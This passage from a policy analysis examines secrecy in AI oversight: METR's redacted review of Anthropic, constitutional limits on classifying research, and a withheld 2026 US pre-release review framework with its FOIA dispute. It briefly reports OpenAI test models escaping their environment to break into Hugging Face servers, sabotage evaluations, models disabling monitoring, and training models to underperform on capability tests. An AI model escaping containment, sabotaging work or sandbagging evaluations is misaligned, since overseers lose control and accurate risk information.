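Two of these choices have drawbacks. Publishing the hacking score would let foreign governments see how capable Cedar is, which might lead them to improve their defenses or speed up their own programs. Publishing the reviewers' objections could make reviewers less frank next time. Under the current rules, an official could probably classify the score, and could withhold the objections as internal deliberation even if they were unclassified. To release the public version reliably, the project would have to decide in advance,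 in its classification guide and publication rules, that scores and objections are public.

Line 6 may be the hardest to publish in full. If its estimate depends on how fast the new training method is improving Cedar's successors, readers would see the conclusion but not the evidence for it.

### AI companies as a comparison

AI companies already guard their weights while publishing a good deal about their models' dangers, including in system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that accompany a new model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. If companies can disclose this much while keeping their weights secret, a government project should be able to as well.

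The most ambitious arrangement began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, much the same access as its employees. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. METR would see more than the public and publish its own conclusions, which Anthropic could not veto, though it could require narrow redactions. Six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

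METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR said it was hard even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

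This is good evidence that secrecy about a technology can spread to findings about its risks even when nothing is classified. But here the secrecy spread from training methods and company data, not from model weights. None of the stated reasons for the redactions concerned theft of a model.

METR's published conclusions were already alarming, and METR was allowed to state when redacted information mattered to them, so the redactions don't prove that Anthropic was hiding bad news. In September 2026, before the new arrangement, Anthropic had been more reluctant about another outside check and declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. But Anthropic redacted nothing from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"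 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although older terms let it veto the whole review. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they probably had fewer commercial secrets to reveal. How much a company redacts may depend as much on the subject of the review as on the company's formal rights.

An outside reader can also catch a misleading public version. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, where the company put its central estimate just under two and said the figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out uncertainty that readers needed, and disclosing that uncertainty would hardly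 have helped a competitor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

Outside reviewers can judge redactions as well as conclusions. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and discussed the redactions in its public review. A government project could similarly let outsiders with security clearances state whether the classified parts support the public summary. But each additional reader is a possible source of leaks. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models from METR in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, though METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive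 information.

Cotra doubts that outside judgment can replace published evidence at this stage. Companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that an auditor can verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. When an accountant certifies a company's books, readers know which rules the accountant applied, but two careful evaluators of AI risk could see the same data and disagree. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for other researchers to see it.

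Legislators have had the same problem. In late November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. On December 4 White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted version, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He conceded that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this did not rule out showing it to the committee. Mowshowitz has suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

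A classified project should therefore be compared with a company that keeps secrets too. In one respect classification might even be better, because some congressional committees routinely receive classified information, while Byrne's committee had to ask a company for a favor. But members of Congress can't easily repeat what they learn in secret, as Ron Wyden's warnings about the Patriot Act showed. An employee who leaks a company's secret usually risks being sued or fired, while one who leaks a classified secret can go to prison. Classification can also last for decades after a secret has lost its value, whereas companies lose interest in guarding a training method once competitors have a better one.

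### Constitutional limits on classifying private research

The First Amendment would make it hard for the government to classify AI research done outside its own project. Under the current executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Mark and Scher conclude that agencies would need a new law from Congress to go further, and that a law classifying private research would probably be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

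Few AI papers would meet that test. Someone who reads about a better training method still needs computers, data and time to use it, so the harm is rarely immediate. A paper that reports a model switching off its monitoring would be even harder to suppress, unless it also explained how to make the model do it. The government would have a much better case for suppressing working instructions for a biological weapon.

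The closest precedent is ambiguous. In 1979 a federal judge relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether born-secret rules can bind a private writer.

The weights probably have less protection as speech. Mark and Scher base this partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged the license requirement for publishing an encryption program. The courts treated source code, which people can read, as speech, but the appeals judges did not extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights are more like object code, since people don't read them to learn what another person thinks. The ruling is not binding, however, and the question remains open.

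Mark and Scher also think courts would probably allow a licensing system in which developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it. If they are right, the government could restrict the release of weights without silencing the people who study them. Constitutional law would then treat the weights file differently from what people know about it, roughly as access control does.

These protections would do much less for people inside a government project. The First Amendment limits the government's power to silence people but generally doesn't require it to publish its own findings. Employees also usually sign away some of their freedom to speak. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he hadn't submitted for review, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information.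 Researchers who moved from a company to a classified project would probably have to accept similar terms.

Outsiders could still publish, but they might have much less to publish about. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that a government project might monopolize the computing power needed for frontier training, which would amount to a ban on doing it elsewhere. University researchers could still criticize the most dangerous models, but they would be unable to build or test anything comparable.

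## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier AI models

In 2026 the US government began reviewing private companies' most capable AI models before release, and it kept much of the process secret. It did not take over any laboratory, so the case is only a partial guide to how a state project would operate. But the dates are well documented, and for most steps it is possible to tell whether officials classified something or declined to publish it.

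### The executive order of June 2

In April, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to produce two things.

One was a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

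The other was a voluntary framework for developers. They could ask the government whether a model was covered and give it access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". They could also help choose those partners, who would get early access partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The order attaches confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements to the government's access but does not classify the framework. It also bars using this part of the order to create a mandatory license for new models.

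The tests probably meet the legal standard for classification, since the government writes them and they measure how well a model can attack computer systems. Secrecy also keeps them useful, because a developer who had seen the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them.

The order is less clear about whether the threshold is classified. A classified process produces it, but officials may share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold was classified too. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about how the NSA would choose models for scrutiny.

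### The halt to CAISI's reports

Before June the government had been fairly open about its testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1. A few days later the department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

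On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. The order came as concern grew that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This concern is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but a weak reason to withhold a warning that a model is easy to hijack.

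Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a similar point in a June 26 letter to two White House officials. Budd (2026) supported the order's security aims and called the NSA's expertise critical. But he noted that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and he asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible". He described an instruction to stop publishing CAISI's reports and did not suggest that officials had classified them.

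The halt was partial. In July CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop or carry out cyberattacks.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, quoted that finding in an August 13 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). He complained that CAISI no longer published what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own 2025 AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna also cited reports that CAISI had removed documentation of its testing agreements with companies.

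Oddly, officials released the hacking results but withheld the propaganda results. If they had simply been extending the secrecy of the NSA's cyber tests, they should have held back the Kimi K3 assessment first. Fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons does not explain withholding a finding that a chatbot repeats Communist Party talking points.

There are more ordinary explanations. Moonshot was releasing Kimi K3 as an open model, whose weights anyone can download, so nobody could hide its abilities for long and its users needed a warning. CAISI was also short of leadership, as its head lost the job after four days in April and the next director resigned in July. It may have dropped the propaganda tests instead of hiding their results. Khanna was relying on press reports, and we can't tell from his letter which of these happened.

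### Trusted partners and a framework for a few companies

The government began restricting access to models before it had finished the framework. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive to Anthropic, which suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued over the framework, points out that the bureau had never used this power to control access to an AI model. Some "trusted partners" got Mythos 5 back before everyone else, but the government didn't publish their names or say how it chose them. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

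OpenAI accepted similar limits without an export order. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were.

In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share and prioritize software vulnerabilities. The White House press release did not identify the participating companies, their terms or the program's legal basis.

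On August 3, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had met its August 1 deadline. The official would not describe it, and said that information being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

The next day, officials went over the framework with company staff at the White House. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

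Some of the contents leaked within hours. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would take part in the review. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

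Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the order did not require the White House to publish the document. In August that was the only apparent reason for withholding it, and the White House declined to comment. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Forlini could not determine whether officials were worried about national security, did not want outside advice or had some other reason.

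Five Democratic senators also wrote to the White House shortly before the meeting to ask how it would evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

### The lawsuit and the index

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed FOIA requests with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the participants' identities and terms, and the legal authority for the program. It sued on September 1, when the agencies had still produced nothing. It told the court that it was not seeking classified information and that the tests and thresholds were "not the subject of these requests".

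It also asked for speed, for two main reasons. Congress might have to decide by September 30 whether to renew a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and GOLD EAGLE depended on that protection. Developers were also releasing new models every few weeks or months, so the government could apply its unpublished rules several times before an ordinary lawsuit ended. In a proposed order for the judge to sign, Protect Democracy (2026) asked for the records by September 30, along with a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record and the reason for withholding it.

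In mid-September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. It covered the framework's text, the documents naming trusted partners, the terms of GOLD EAGLE as companies had received them, and records identifying the legal authority for both programs. The government replied on October 30. It had found 30 records with 60 pages in total, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the index record by record:

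| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, appears because officials drew the partners' names from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

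The index shows that officials were still clearing partners for early access in mid-September, so the system was already in use. The government's only record on legal authority was a draft order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version, that includes a discussion of authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index lists nothing described as terms for GOLD EAGLE, so either no such document existed or the search missed it.

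Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the withholdings as of November 6.

### How an "unclassified" document came under Exemption 1

Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, so the government's claim in October seems to contradict the reports from August. Constantin (2026) had stated in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not.

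The early reports may have been too confident. They relied on the official's remark about unclassified information and on the order, which does not designate the framework as classified. But the order does not forbid classifying the framework, and the official did not explicitly say whether it was classified.

The framework may also be partly classified. If one paragraph states the NSA's threshold, the whole document carries a classification marking, even if the other six pages contain nothing sensitive. An official could then loosely call the framework unclassified in August, and a lawyer could accurately invoke Exemption 1 in October. But FOIA requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and the government told Protect Democracy that none of the 30 records had any such parts.

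The third possibility is that officials classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. Obama's classification order allows this only document by document, and only if a senior official personally takes part in or directs the decision. No public evidence shows that this happened here. If it did, officials would have classified the rules only when they needed a legal reason to withhold them.

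The way officials shared the information makes it less likely that they treated all of it as classified from the start. They went over the framework with company staff, several of whom then described it to reporters, and they sent the partners' names to companies mostly by email. Still, some company employees hold clearances, and officials may have used a secure network or kept the classified parts out of the meeting.

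In their letter, government officials wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. That wording does not quite match the standard for either Secret ("serious") or Top Secret ("exceptionally grave"), so the letter does little to clarify which level applies.

The other exemptions vary in how well they fit the framework. The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the 2015 law on cyber threats, which shields threat data and defensive measures that companies share with the government. The government wrote the framework itself, though the document may repeat something a company supplied. Exemption 5 generally doesn't protect a policy that the government has adopted and now follows. The government has a better argument if the framework was still under discussion, and Forlini reported in August that it was unclear whether the text was final. The government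 also claims a separate privilege for communications with the president, which can cover finished documents.

Withholding all seven pages is the hardest part to defend. The order already lists the subjects the framework must cover, and Axios reports that in one sentence the government promises not to restrict open models after release. Publishing that sentence seems unlikely to damage national security. A judge could read the whole document in private in well under an hour.

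### The government's reasons and what they cover

Officials have never published a full argument for keeping the framework secret. Most of the case for secrecy has to be pieced together from the index, the order and the fears reported in June.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests, since a realistic one may contain a working attack. There is also a reasonable case for protecting partners' names. A bank or power company with early access to a model that is very good at hacking would attract anyone who wanted to steal that access. Its name also comes from a developer's confidential customer list, which competitors would like to see. These reasons don't justify withholding the rules for choosing partners or the number of partners in each industry. The risk of theft also shrinks once the model is on general sale, so the names could be published then.

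Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. A developer who knew the exact score could keep a model just below it to avoid review. This would do no harm if the score measured danger perfectly, since the developer would have to make the model less dangerous to lower its score. But a test is only a sample, and a developer could train a model to do worse on the kind of task tested while it stayed just as dangerous elsewhere.

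Michelle De Mooy, a technology policy specialist, has proposed publishing the criteria and keeping the tests secret. As a hypothetical example, the government could announce that a model is covered if it can break into an ordinary company's network without human help, but keep secret the 40 networks it uses for testing and the number a model has to breach. Developers would then know roughly whether their models were covered. If the government cleared one company's model in three days and held a rival's for thirty, outsiders could compare the two models' published hacking scores and ask why. At present they can't be sure that hacking ability was the reason for the longer review.

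This would leave some disputes unresolved, because outsiders still could not check the result of a particular secret test. Someone with a clearance and no stake in the outcome would have to check it for them. And if the leaks are accurate, the current framework has hardly any criteria to publish, since it doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Publishing it would expose that vagueness and might embarrass officials, but the classification order forbids them to classify a document to avoid embarrassment.

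### The objections

Protect Democracy argued that people cannot hold the government to rules they have never seen. A company left off the partner list doesn't know why, and a court can't easily review an unannounced decision. Protect Democracy also objected on safety grounds. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August 26, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on the failure, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Researchers working on fixes still couldn't tell whether the government's review tested for this kind of failure, although the government could tell them in a sentence without revealing a test.

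In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner is more concerned about favoritism. He thinks the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic in June. Under secret rules, he writes, the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

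These examples are hypothetical, and Conner offers no evidence that either has happened. He concedes that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he is right that outsiders currently could not tell a legitimate restriction from a corrupt one. He wants Congress to let presidents restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

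Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that there may be good reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress needed the text while it was writing its own rules, and that sharing the document only with the largest companies could entrench them. Smaller developers had raised a similar concern with Nolan in August, saying they feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

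*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) names the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute alongside Public Citizen, a consumer group. The coalition's members want different things from AI policy. Adam Thierer of R Street fears an arbitrary licensing system, while Americans for Responsible Innovation has campaigned for enforceable federal rules. Their agreement on release is therefore better evidence than a letter from one side would be. However, the Center for American Progress also signed the letter, so Conner's article is not independent of it.

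The government could partly address the concern about Congress by briefing members in confidence, but that would not help the smaller developers or the researchers.

### Whether secrecy spread

The change at CAISI is the best evidence that secrecy spread, because it is the only part of the case with a clear before and after. In May the government announced its testing agreements and published a detailed evaluation. By August it had reportedly removed documentation of the agreements and stopped publishing one kind of finding. The framework allows no such comparison because it was secret from the day officials finished it.

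The stated grounds for withholding the framework expanded. Secrecy began in June with a cyber test, where it was easy to justify. In August officials treated publishing the rules for using the test as optional. By the end of October they were claiming that disclosing any part of those rules would cause grave damage. But if the framework contains the NSA's threshold, part of that claim may have been true all along.

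The classified tests may also have had little to do with the decision to withhold the framework. GOLD EAGLE's terms and legal basis stayed unpublished too, and nobody has suggested that they contain secret benchmarks. The administration negotiates privately with a few large companies, and it might have withheld the framework even if every test had been public. But it does not hide all of its AI policy. In September Trump and six companies agreed to a four-point plan for audits and internal controls, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* was able to report its name, signers and main points. Officials may be less willing to publish the framework because it describes how they will use their own power, whereas the plan describes what companies promise to do.

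None of this secrecy was adopted to protect model weights. The only part of the framework known to concern theft is its rules on storage, access and logs, and knowing that a developer keeps logs would be of little help to a thief. So the case cannot show that guarding weights leads to secrecy about risks. It is better evidence that capability tests lead to secrecy, and a state project would also run such tests and would probably classify them.

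The reviewed models belong to private companies, which can make some information more public than it would be in a state project and other information less so. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack in detail because OpenAI published a report and invited outsiders to investigate, and a state project might do neither. But the partner lists are secret partly because they reveal companies' customers, and that reason for secrecy would not apply to a state project with no customers.

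The case is also only a few months old. The advisers' report against the hydrogen bomb took about 25 years to become public, but a judge could order the framework's release within weeks, or Trump could publish it at any time.

Much of the missing information may not be classified. The order classifies the tests, and the government now says that the framework and the partners' names are classified too. But it withheld the draft order and its discussion of legal authority only as internal deliberation and legal advice, and no one has reported that CAISI's unpublished findings are classified. Stricter limits on classification would not release either. Congress could require the administration to publish its legal basis for reviewing models, and require CAISI to publish its evaluations with any dangerous details removed.
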